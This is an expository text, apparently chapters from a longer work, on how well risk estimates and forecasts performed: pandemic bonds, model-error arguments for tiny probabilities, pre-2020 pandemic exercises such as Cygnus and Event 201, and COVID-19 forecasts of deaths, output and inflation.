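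The 2020 payout weakened that last objection, since donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the life of the scheme and countries received nearly twice as much. The Bank also compared the bonds with ordinary insurance against a worst case. A separate cash fund had paid $61.4 million to fight Ebola. Tore Godal, a Norwegian global health adviser who had reviewed the plan, told MyJoyOnline that the experiment had been necessary. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* conceded the faults but pointed to successful earthquake bonds in Mexico and Peru.

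An event with a 14% chance is unremarkable, so the payout doesn't show that the modeled probability was wrong. The larger failure was in the trigger, which relied on official case counts. Countries with few tests report few cases, so such a trigger can be slowest where help is most needed. When COVID-19 met the trigger, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total, but that low count may reflect limited testing rather than an early payout.

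The World Bank did not renew the pandemic cover, but it still issues bonds for storms, including $200 million of cover for Jamaica priced in May (World Bank, 2026). Storm triggers are much easier to design than pandemic triggers because instruments record a storm's strength within hours.

### The chance that the model is wrong

All these models can give very low probabilities for events outside anyone's experience. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such figures at face value. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

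P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The analyst's report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, then the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall probability. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure.

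A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider in New York, which put the yearly chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although no one could have observed the Earth's destruction. Correcting this flaw lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion a year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger was greater.

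Doubt about a model could lower a moderate probability as easily as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. They accept that the doubt never disappears, but point out that independent arguments can reduce it. A later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge. It added that if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars struck by cosmic rays would still rule out rapid destruction of the Earth.

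The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and they use 1 in 1,000 only as an illustration. The formula shows why a tiny estimate is unreliable, but not what should replace it. It also shows when further precision is pointless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance that the argument fails and the chance of catastrophe if it does were each one in a billion, their product would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger.

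The same reasoning applies to less extreme estimates. If the 1975 reactor study had a 16% chance of missing a route to meltdown with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, the overall yearly risk of meltdown would be about 1 in 5,000, which matches the rate later observed.

### Errors that recur and repairs that help

Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Most of the errors in the reactor, rocket, insurance and banking cases were in the model. Analysts left out a shared cause, assumed a machine was mature, used old property values or treated a calm period as typical, and checking the arithmetic would not have caught any of these mistakes.

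Accidents and crises led to improvements. After Three Mile Island, operators received realistic control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and analysts built separate risk models for individual plants. Safie and Fuller describe how NASA widely adopted quantitative risk methods after Challenger. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk eventually fell almost tenfold. After the financial crisis, regulators required banks to calculate a second value-at-risk figure based on a year of severe stress, and later adopted a measure that averages the losses on the worst days. Insurers now use catastrophe models routinely, although the modeler writing in Insurance Journal still finds outdated property values in their data.

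Such repairs may prevent ordinary accidents without making the worst ones less severe. Wheatley and colleagues found that costly nuclear accidents became rarer per reactor from the 1970s, and that their median damage fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island. But the tail of the damage distribution became much fatter, with an exponent of about 0.55, and Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the damage from 174 accidents since 1946.

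Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for risks that analysts have missed, based on the record of similar systems. For the Soviet Soyuz rocket family, which was developed in a hurry, the initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas it was about three times, and for Delta, which reused proven parts, the two were almost equal. Someone assessing a new technology that lacks such a record, such as AI, has to borrow the multiplier from another field. Multipliers of this size correct only moderate errors. Raising an estimate of one in a billion tenfold still leaves it a hundred times lower than the one in a million in Ord and colleagues' example.

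## What pandemic scenarios and exercises foresaw and missed before 2020

Before COVID-19, governments prepared for pandemics largely by writing scenarios and rehearsing them with ministers, officials and business leaders. Several scenarios describe things that later happened, and the best known, from October 2019, features a new coronavirus. Most gave no probability, so we can't score them as forecasts, but we can compare their claims about what would follow if a pandemic came with what happened in COVID-19.

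### How planners build a scenario

Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s. Peter Schwartz, who later led Shell's scenario team, set out a widely used version in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2017), in *The SPARS Pandemic, 2025-2028*, used a similar method to write a story about a fictional coronavirus for people who communicate health risks. The method has five main steps:

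1. Start from a focal question, usually a decision that someone has to make. For SPARS it was how officials should talk to the public about drugs and vaccines in an emergency.
2. List the driving forces that could affect the answer, such as technology, politics and trust in government.
3. Pick the forces that are both important and uncertain, often two. The SPARS team chose people's access to information technology and how divided society would be.
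4. Combine the uncertainties into different worlds and write storylines. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four worlds. The SPARS team set its story in a divided society with plentiful technology, which it called "the echo-chamber".
5. Choose warning signs that would show which world is approaching. For the echo chamber, a planner might watch for falling vaccination rates in particular communities.

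Wack argued that forecasts tend to fail when people need them most, because they assume that tomorrow will resemble today. Shell's planners had described a sharp rise in oil prices before it happened in 1973. Users of scenario planning say it helps managers notice change early and test a plan against several futures. Psychologists have since tested some of these benefits in experiments, but Shell's experience is a single success, described mostly by people who took part in it.

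Schwartz advised planners not to attach probabilities to scenarios, because managers would then take only the most likely one seriously. The probability of a detailed story is also misleadingly small. If a story has ten independent details, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all ten come true is about 1 in 1,000, even if the general danger is quite likely. Without probabilities, though, a reader who has to divide a budget between pandemics and floods can't tell from the scenario which is more likely.

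### Warnings on record

The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for policymakers, mentioned pandemics in four consecutive outlooks. *Mapping the Global Future* (2004) reported that some experts thought a new pandemic was only a matter of time, and warned that one could halt travel and trade for a long time. *Global Trends 2025* (2008) described a new respiratory disease that would probably start where many people live close to animals, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia, and return in waves every few months. It considered avian influenza a likely cause but also mentioned the SARS coronavirus. Its worst case had hundreds of millions of deaths, far more than COVID-19 caused. *Global Trends 2030* (2012) included an easily transmitted respiratory pathogen among the most disruptive events possible. One of three scenarios in *Paradox of Progress* (2017) has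 a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduces travel and slows trade.

The UK Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), which looked five years ahead, was more specific. It divided human disease into two categories. An influenza pandemic might cause symptoms in up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. An emerging infectious disease, such as Ebola, Zika or MERS, might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100, and the Cabinet Office thought it less likely to spread within the UK. The planned response to influenza relied on stockpiled antiviral drugs, protective equipment for emergency workers, good hygiene, and a vaccine after at least four to six months.

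COVID-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. That is well within the range for influenza, but more than 2,000 times the figure for emerging diseases, the category to which COVID-19 belonged.

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* explains that officials choose a reasonable worst case after excluding "highly implausible scenarios", so they have to judge probability even when a scenario is published without one. For new coronaviruses, they had only two cases to judge from, SARS, which emerged in 2002, and MERS, which emerged in 2012. Neither became a pandemic, but with only two cases, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a new coronavirus would cause one was 78%. Officials therefore could not use this record to rule out a coronavirus pandemic.

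### Four exercises

Participants in an exercise make decisions inside a scenario. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a British exercise with more than 950 participants. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies and 12 states. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security organized two exercises for invited audiences. Its *Clade X* page lists ten players, many of them former senior officials, who acted as American government leaders. Its *Event 201* page lists 15 players from business, government and public health.

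| Exercise | Pathogen | Assumed toll | Period | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, October 2016 | "Swan flu", a pandemic influenza | Up to half the UK population affected, 200,000–400,000 excess deaths | Three days, set in week seven | Antiviral drugs, cancelled operations, rationing of hospital care |
| Clade X, May 2018 | Parainfluenza virus engineered with genes from Nipah virus | 150 million deaths, 15 million of them American | A year or more | Four-week ban on travel from Germany and Venezuela, no medical aid to Venezuela |
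| Crimson Contagion, January–August 2019 | H7N9 influenza from China | 110 million Americans ill, 586,000 dead | Main exercise set several weeks into the outbreak | Social distancing, requests for supplies, some school closures |
| Event 201, October 2019 | Coronavirus that passed from bats to pigs to people | 65 million deaths | 18 months | Organizers urged countries to keep trade and travel going, share medical supplies and provide emergency finance |

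The death toll in Cygnus assumed that half of about 60 million people would fall ill and 1.5% of those would die, which gives 450,000 deaths. Public Health England's report has that figure in its section on excess deaths, but 200,000–400,000 in its introduction. The planners had lowered the fatality rate from the government's worst case of 2.5% to allow for antiviral drugs. At 2.5%, the same calculation gives 750,000 deaths, the top of the register's range.

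Players in Clade X had to act on estimates that turned out to be far too low. A month into the exercise's timeline, modeling suggested 0.5 to 2 million American deaths over the next year, according to Global Health Now's *Clade X* (2018). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X policy recommendations* (2018) gives a final toll of 15 million within a year, while Business Insider reports that the scenario ended at 20 months with 15 to 20 million American deaths.

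Event 201's toll of 65 million deaths came from simulating an uncontrolled outbreak of a fictional virus, and was not a forecast of what a coronavirus would do. Adalja and Warmbrod (2019), in *CAPS*, gave the virus a fatality rate of 7%, and each case at first infected 1.74 other people on average. The virus that causes COVID-19 spread faster but killed a much smaller share of the people it infected. Rivers (2019), in *Event 201 Model*, simulated the spread among 300 large cities "in the absence of adequate control measures". Rivers pointed out that in real outbreaks people change their behavior, which tends to slow the spread.

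### The scenarios compared with COVID-19

In the table below, an item counts as foreseen if at least one document described it clearly, and as partly foreseen if a document described only a weaker version. Two further sources are the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020), which contains the recommendations from Event 201, and its *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (2018).

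| Item | What happened in COVID-19 | Verdict | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of pathogen | A new coronavirus | Foreseen | Event 201 used one, though Cygnus and Crimson Contagion used influenza |
| Spread without symptoms | People without symptoms caused a large share of infections | Partly foreseen | *Global Trends 2025* mentioned travelers without symptoms; in Adalja and Warmbrod, people with mild symptoms spread the virus |
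| Equipment shortages | Hospitals ran short of masks and gowns | Foreseen | The official report on Crimson Contagion |
| Border closures | Most countries restricted entry, a few for about two years | Foreseen | The Clade X slides and the Event 201 recommendations |
| Misinformation | False claims spread about the virus, treatments and vaccines | Foreseen | The Event 201 recommendations |
| Long lockdowns | Governments ordered most people to stay at home for weeks or months | Missed | None of these documents |
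| School closures | Most countries closed schools, often for months | Partly foreseen | Public Health England recommended a study of their effects |
| Speed of vaccines | Britain authorized one 11 months after the first reports of the disease | Partly foreseen | The Clade X slides expected a wait of more than 12 months |
| Scale of state support | Governments paid the wages of millions of workers | Partly foreseen | The Event 201 recommendations called for more emergency finance but gave no amounts |

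This test is generous because an item counts as foreseen if any one document got it right, whereas a government has to act on its own plans. If only the 2017 register and Cygnus counted, the coronavirus and the border closures would both have been missed.

Forecasts of when a vaccine would arrive also erred in both directions. Event 201 assumed "no possibility" of a vaccine in the first year. That was too pessimistic by a few weeks for the first doses, but about right for most of the world's population. The British register's estimate of four to six months was for influenza, for which manufacturers already had a way to make vaccines, and was far too short for a coronavirus. Only the *Clade X model* (2018) treated the date as uncertain, comparing vaccines that arrived after 6, 9, 12 and 18 months.

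The organizers of Event 201 foresaw border closures and hoped to prevent them. Their recommendations describe some past border measures and closures of shops and other businesses as unjustified, and attribute much of the likely economic harm to "counterproductive behavior" by individuals, companies and countries. They didn't discuss the possibility that governments would close much of their economies for months to save lives.

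Cygnus had a different limitation. It began in week seven, with the disease already widespread, so no one had to decide whether to try to stop it. Participants planned for 30–35% of staff to be absent at any one time, mainly through illness, and some thought caring duties would raise this to 40%. They did not plan for governments to tell healthy people to stay at home. Public Health England admitted that the scenario and the participants' decisions rested on "unsubstantiated assumptions about the reaction of the public".

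Yet Cygnus also produced a specific warning about social care. The National Health Service planned to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. They couldn't count the available places accurately because private companies provided many of them. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without testing them for the virus.

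### The findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in July 2024. It concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and identified five main flaws in the assessment of risk:

- Officials relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
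- They planned to deal with the effects of a disease rather than to stop it spreading.
- They gave too little thought to how one failure could cause others.
- They neglected long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people.
- They didn't connect the assessment of risk closely enough to the plan for dealing with it.

It was sensible to consider influenza the most likely cause of the next pandemic, since it had caused four since 1918 and coronaviruses had caused none. The mistakes were to estimate the worst case for other new diseases at 100 deaths and to have only one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza.

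Planning for influenza doesn't explain the second flaw either. *National Pandemic Influenza Exercise*, the report on Australia's Exercise Cumpston, describes a four-day simulation in October 2006 that began with sick passengers arriving on an international flight and tested whether the health system could contain the disease. Britain had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice in February 2016. By 2020, officials had not settled the questions that exercise raised about quarantine and contact tracing.

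The Inquiry recommended that the UK government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases, hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and invite outsiders to challenge official advice. The government's 2026 register covers pandemics in general, but its worst case still assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, as the 2017 register did for influenza.

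### The Global Health Security Index

According to the Inquiry, people widely believed in 2019 that the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The Global Health Security Index supported this belief. First published that October by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center and the Economist Intelligence Unit, it scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9, while New Zealand scored 54. By the end of 2020, the United States and the UK had some of the highest recorded Covid-19 death rates among rich countries, and New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths.

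Researchers soon found that the index had predicted outcomes poorly across many countries. In 2020 Abbey and colleagues reported that it did not predict how well members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, responded. Haider and colleagues found no correlation between its scores and how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. A 2022 study of 177 countries and territories in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but it did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and each other.

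Defenders of the Global Health Security Index reply that it measures what a country is able to do, not whether its leaders do it. They can also point out that its creators warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, and that the average score was only 40.2 out of 100. But predicting which countries will suffer least requires a forecast of how leaders and the public will behave, and by the defenders' own account the index doesn't provide one.

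Countries with high scores on the index tend to be rich, with older populations and more complete records of deaths, and both raise their recorded COVID-19 death rates. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age. They found that, with these changes, countries with higher scores had lower mortality, although the United States still did much worse than its score suggested. The adjustments are reasonable and show that the early studies were too harsh. But the team made them after the outcomes were known, and an association across many countries is weak evidence about any one of them.

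### The pandemics that did not come

People remember Event 201 because it resembled what happened. The Johns Hopkins Center's earlier exercises, Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005), were about smallpox. Of the nine exercises and scenarios mentioned here, three used a coronavirus, three influenza, two smallpox and one an engineered virus. They were varied enough that one was likely to resemble the next pandemic, whatever its cause. The Center said in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (January 24, 2020) that Event 201 had not been a prediction and that the inputs to its model were not similar to the new virus.

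Several specific warnings also proved wrong or greatly exaggerated. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine influenza that never spread beyond one army base. In 2005 David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' response to avian influenza, said a human pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million people, but that pandemic hasn't happened. When a different swine influenza caused a pandemic in 2009, British officials prepared for as many as 65,000 deaths, and fewer than 500 people in Britain died.

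A mild pandemic is weak evidence that the next one will be mild. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2010) left its assessment of pandemic risk unchanged after the 2009 pandemic, noting that the three influenza pandemics of the 20th century had differed in severity. But false alarms use up money and public patience, and governments faced criticism after 2009 for buying vaccines and drugs they did not use.

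The American outlooks had the opposite problem, because a warning that a pandemic will come sooner or later can hardly be proved wrong. Marani and colleagues' historical estimate for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, 1.7% a year, implies a 24% chance of at least one in the 16 years from 2004 to 2019. Anyone who repeated the warning throughout that period was pointing to a real danger, but had a 76% chance of seeing no such epidemic before 2020. The outlooks gave no such probability, so readers couldn't tell whether they were being warned of a large danger or a small one.

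### Whether the warnings changed anything

Organizers usually say that exercises are meant to improve preparation, not to predict. By that measure, Cygnus had a mixed record. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and made 22 recommendations. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that the government accepted all of them and acted on each. But the Inquiry heard that only eight were complete by June 2020, and found that planning for a no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from pandemic work.

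The exercise showed that ministers would need to relax many legal rules quickly, and one of its recommendations led officials to draft an influenza bill that later became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

The two exercises of 2019 came too late to make much difference. Participants in Crimson Contagion found that the health department and the federal emergency agency used different information systems and sent the White House separate briefings, so it was unclear which briefings were official. The agencies had only months to fix this before the first American cases. The Johns Hopkins Center and its partners issued the recommendations from Event 201 on January 17, 2020, more than two weeks after China reported the first cases of COVID-19.

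Earlier outbreaks had a clearer effect on preparation than any of these exercises. After SARS and MERS, researchers began to develop coronavirus vaccines. This work, which Adalja and Warmbrod mentioned in the material for Event 201, helps explain why COVID-19 vaccines arrived sooner than the scenario allowed. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, acknowledges the record speed but says the vaccine was still not available quickly enough. CEPI now wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days.

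## How forecasts of deaths, output and inflation turned out in COVID-19

By the spring of 2020, the pandemic had begun, and forecasters had to estimate how many people it would kill and how it would affect the economy. Many published dated numbers that anyone can now check.

### Deaths

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports how 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public answered four questions. Nearly everyone answered between April 7 and 12, 2020. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists. For each question, people gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

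| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Public whose range did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

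Calibrated ranges would have contained the outcome about 75% of the time. The experts fell well short of this but did much better than the public. Numeracy helped only a little. Of the members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, 16% gave a range that contained the death toll.

The survey is weaker evidence about calibration than its size suggests. Everyone was forecasting the same death toll, so if they all relied on the same news, even a calibrated group could all miss one time in four. The infection and death outcomes are also linked, because Recchia and colleagues calculated infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate. Still, the experts' medians were too low on deaths and too high on the worldwide fatality rate, which looks more like the result of overly narrow ranges than of shared bad luck.

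Other early surveys found the same optimism. In March 2020, health workers and the public in the UK both underestimated the size and length of the pandemic, according to *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey from mid-March in which the median forecast of deaths by the end of the year was exceeded in 16 days. But predictions in an outbreak can also be too high. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" predictions were higher than the final toll.

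Groups of experts did better than individuals. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed American specialists in modeling infectious disease and averaged their probabilities. On March 16, 2020, when the United States had reported fewer than 100 deaths, the group gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 by the end of the year. The final count was 336,802. Over five surveys, the group's median forecasts went from 150,000 to more than 250,000, so the lowest was less than half of the outcome. But all five of its ranges contained the outcome. (Four were 90% ranges and the last was an 80% range.)

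Averaging forecasts helps because experts disagree. If one expects 10,000 to 30,000 deaths and another expects 60,000 to 100,000, the average gives half its weight to each range, so it is wider than either forecast. The extra width offsets individual overconfidence, but it can make the range too wide to plan with. At the end of March, for example, the top of the group's range was 1.7 million deaths.

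The way deaths are counted can affect a forecast's error as much as the forecast itself does. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's median forecast in *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) was 2.04 million deaths worldwide before 2021, with a 50% range of 1.52 to 2.91 million. The site settled the question at 5.08 million. In Metaculus' *How many deaths related to COVID-19 will be reported* (2020), a smaller crowd forecast only the deaths that the World Health Organization would report. Its median was 1.51 million, and the reported total was 1.80 million. The first median was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the second by a factor of 1.2. Much of that difference comes from deaths that countries never reported.

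### Why nobody can score Imperial College's half a million deaths

Also on March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published projections of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behavior. These became the best-known projections of the pandemic. Critics later compared them with the much lower death tolls of 2020 and concluded that the model had failed.

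That comparison is a mistake, because the team had called this case unlikely and had also projected far fewer deaths under strict restrictions. Each figure was conditional on a response. An unconditional forecast has to combine them:

P(deaths > d) = Σ P(s) × P(deaths > d | s)

Here s stands for each possible response by governments and the public. An epidemiological model supplies the second factor but not the first, which is a forecast about politics and behavior.

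Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forecasters accept the same model, which predicts 500,000 deaths with no response, 250,000 with mild restrictions and 40,000 with strict ones. The first forecaster gives these responses probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%, and so expects 115,500 deaths. The second gives them probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and expects 258,000. The second forecast is more than twice the first only because the forecasters disagree about how likely each response is.

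The timing of the response matters as much as its strictness. If infections double every three and a half days, as they roughly did in Britain in mid-March, delaying restrictions by a week means starting them with four times as many infections.

Imperial's highest figure was never tested, because no country let the virus spread while everyone behaved as usual, and the report itself helped persuade governments to act. The assumptions behind the figure can still be checked, and the March report wasn't alarmist about the fatality rate. It assumed that 0.9% of infected people in Britain would die, whereas the estimate that Recchia and colleagues later used as the true figure, also from Imperial, was 1.18%.

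McAndrew and Reich also asked their experts for conditional forecasts, such as how many daily cases Georgia would report if it kept loosening its restrictions and how many if it didn't. Georgia could follow only one of those paths, so half the answers can never be scored.

### What the cost models left out

British output fell by about 10% in 2020, far more than the simplest estimate of a pandemic's cost would imply. That estimate counts only the work that people miss because they are ill or dead. About 9.5% of the UK's population caught the virus that year. If each infected worker missed 14 of roughly 250 working days, about 0.5% of the year's work was lost to illness. Deaths amounted to 0.1% of the population, and most of the dead had already retired. Doubling the total to allow for people who stayed at home to care for relatives gives a loss not much above 1%.

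Economists knew before 2020 that illness and death account for only part of a pandemic's economic cost. *Global Macroeconomic Consequences of Pandemic Influenza* (Warwick McKibbin and Alexandra Sidorenko, 2006) modelled four kinds of shock to the world economy: a smaller workforce, higher business costs, a shift in what consumers buy, and investors' reassessment of which countries are risky. In the model, a mild pandemic that killed 1.4 million people reduced world output by 0.8%, and the most severe, which killed 142 million, reduced it by 12.6%.

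In *Pandemic risk: how large are the expected losses?* (2018), Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated that pandemics cause an average loss of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income. The estimate averages over years with and without pandemics, and adds lost income to a money value for the lives lost, which makes up most of the total. It is useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention each year. COVID-19 doesn't directly test it, because the figure is a long-run average and not a forecast of how much output would fall in one bad year.

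The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which builds catastrophe scenarios for businesses, published a pandemic scenario in 2015 and used macroeconomic models to estimate its effect on the world economy. The centre's review of its record, discussed below, covers forecasts from 2020 and does not compare the 2015 scenario with what happened.

The most direct test is a paper that McKibbin and Roshen Fernando released on March 2, 2020, nine days before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. McKibbin and Fernando (2020), in *Global Macroeconomic Scenarios of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe its seven scenarios. In three of them China contained the disease, and in the other four it spread across the world. The model had 24 countries and regions and six economic sectors, and the authors estimated the shocks in four main steps:

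1. Assume an infection rate and a fatality rate for China.
2. Adjust them for each other country, using its population density, tourism and health system.
3. Convert illness, deaths and time spent caring for relatives into lost work.
4. Add higher business costs, lower demand in exposed sectors, higher returns demanded by investors and more government spending, scaled largely from China's experience of SARS in 2003.

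The mildest of the temporary global scenarios assumed 15.2 million deaths in the first year. Its assumptions for the UK and the United States were close to what happened. The table compares its results with each country's growth shortfall, which is the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) January 2020 forecast of that year's growth minus actual growth.

| | Deaths in the scenario | Reported deaths in 2020 | Output loss in the scenario | Actual shortfall |
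|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 64,000 | 75,000 | 1.5% | 11–12% |
| United States | 236,000 | 337,000 | 2.0% | about 4% |
| China | 2.8 million | under 5,000 | 1.6% | about 4% |

China reported almost none of the deaths in the scenario but lost more than twice as much output as in the scenario. In the model, economic damage rises with infections and deaths. In 2020, some of the damage came from efforts to prevent infections, and those efforts could keep deaths low while greatly reducing output.

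In a talk also called *Global Macroeconomic Scenarios of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, McKibbin (2022) similarly said that counting only the costs of illness and death "greatly underestimates economic costs", and acknowledged that the March 2020 paper had left out shutdowns. Including shutdowns in later work raised the estimated costs, but he attributed most of the loss to changes in behavior. That division comes from his own model, which had to assume how much people would have stayed at home without shutdowns, but independent evidence supports it. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare American businesses on either side of borders between places with different rules. Customer visits fell by about 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall.

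### Too gloomy once lockdowns began

After governments closed large parts of their economies, forecasters knew about the shock that earlier models had left out, but many then overestimated the economic damage. Kelly's 2021 review, *How well did economic models perform in the COVID-19 economic crisis?*, compared forecasts for 19 large economies, which together produce 80% of world output, with actual results. Most of these economies did better than forecasters had expected in May 2020.

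There were large exceptions. In April 2020 the IMF cut its growth forecasts for that year by 7.9 percentage points for both the United States and the UK, according to figures that McKibbin and Fernando collected. The actual shortfall was about half that size in the United States and about one and a half times that size in the UK. Kelly also found that forecasts for India, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia got worse as the year went on.

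Kelly's main explanation is that economists failed to allow for the scale of government support. Countries that spent more per person tended to beat their forecasts by more. This correlation covers only a small number of countries, and richer countries also had more workers who could work from home. But support plausibly mattered a great deal, and the amounts were political decisions that no economic model produced.

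The Cambridge centre had also turned the range of published forecasts into four variants for each country, from L1 (mildest) to L4 (worst). Output ended up between L1 and L4 in 17 of the 19 economies, and Kelly concluded that businesses using the variants "were not caught out".

Whether this is a success depends on how wide the ranges were and how often they were supposed to be right. Seventeen out of 19 is 89%, which would be excellent for a 90% range and poor for a 99% one. A range from total collapse to a boom would have scored 19 out of 19 and told a business nothing. Gneiting and Raftery's work on proper scoring rules includes a score that accounts for width. For a 90% range, where lower is better, it is

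score = width + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

Suppose one forecaster predicts that output will change by between −15% and +3%, and another predicts between −8% and −2%. Lower scores are better. If output falls by 4%, both ranges contain the outcome, so each forecaster's score is the width of the range, 18 for the first and 6 for the second. If output falls by 10%, the first still scores 18, but the second scores 6 + 20 × 2 = 46 because the outcome is 2 points outside the range. The narrow range is the better forecast only if its average miss, counting hits as zero, is less than 0.6 points.

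The Cambridge variants also had an advantage over anything written before the pandemic, because the centre built them in 2020 from forecasts by people who already knew about the lockdowns. The 19 economies all went through the same shock, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 separate crises would be. The variants look like a good tool for a company that can afford to prepare for the whole range, but their coverage alone is little help to a company that has to choose which outcomes to prepare for.

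### The recovery and inflation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes forecasts for them twice a year. *Macroeconomic policies and OECD policy advice during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Koelle, Kwak and Brunnengräber, 2026) reviews the four sets published from June 2020 to December 2021. All three authors work for the OECD, but their assessment is candid.

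The forecasts repeatedly underestimated the recovery. In December 2020 the OECD expected output in the average member country to return to its pre-pandemic level in late 2022, almost three years after the pandemic began, but the recovery took only five quarters.

Part of this error came from inaccurate early data. In May 2021, official statistics put the average country's first-quarter output 3% below its pre-pandemic level, but later revisions reduced the gap to less than 1%. Slovenia's growth was initially reported at a yearly rate of 6% and later revised to 18.1%. Statisticians took more than two years to correct many of these figures. A forecast that matched the revised figures would have looked too optimistic in 2021.

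The mistake about output then affected forecasts of inflation. An economy with many idle workers and factories can usually grow without pushing up prices much, and the OECD overestimated such spare capacity in 33 of 38 countries. Unemployment was no longer a reliable check on these estimates, because governments were paying firms to keep workers they didn't need. In May 2021 the OECD wrote that spare capacity "should prevent a significant and sustained pick-up in underlying inflation".

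In 2020 one forecaster predicted average inflation of around 1% for 2021, and the outcome was just under 3%. In December 2021 the same forecaster judged that inflation in the median country had peaked at about 4.5% and would return to 2% within a year. Inflation reached 5.4% that month, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. US inflation peaked at 9.1% in 2022.

Koelle and colleagues found similar errors in Consensus Forecasts, which averages private forecasts from banks and research firms. They also report that the IMF and major central banks missed the surge. Comparing forecasters with each other can't reveal an error that nearly all of them make.

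In June 2020 the OECD expected low inflation "in the absence of protracted supply cuts". That condition failed when a shortage of computer chips, disrupted shipping and a ship stuck in the Suez Canal held back supply. The OECD later attributed about half of the rise in inflation during 2020–21 to supply and half to demand, so the failed condition excuses only part of the error. The forecasts were also at fault for not stating how likely supply problems were to last.

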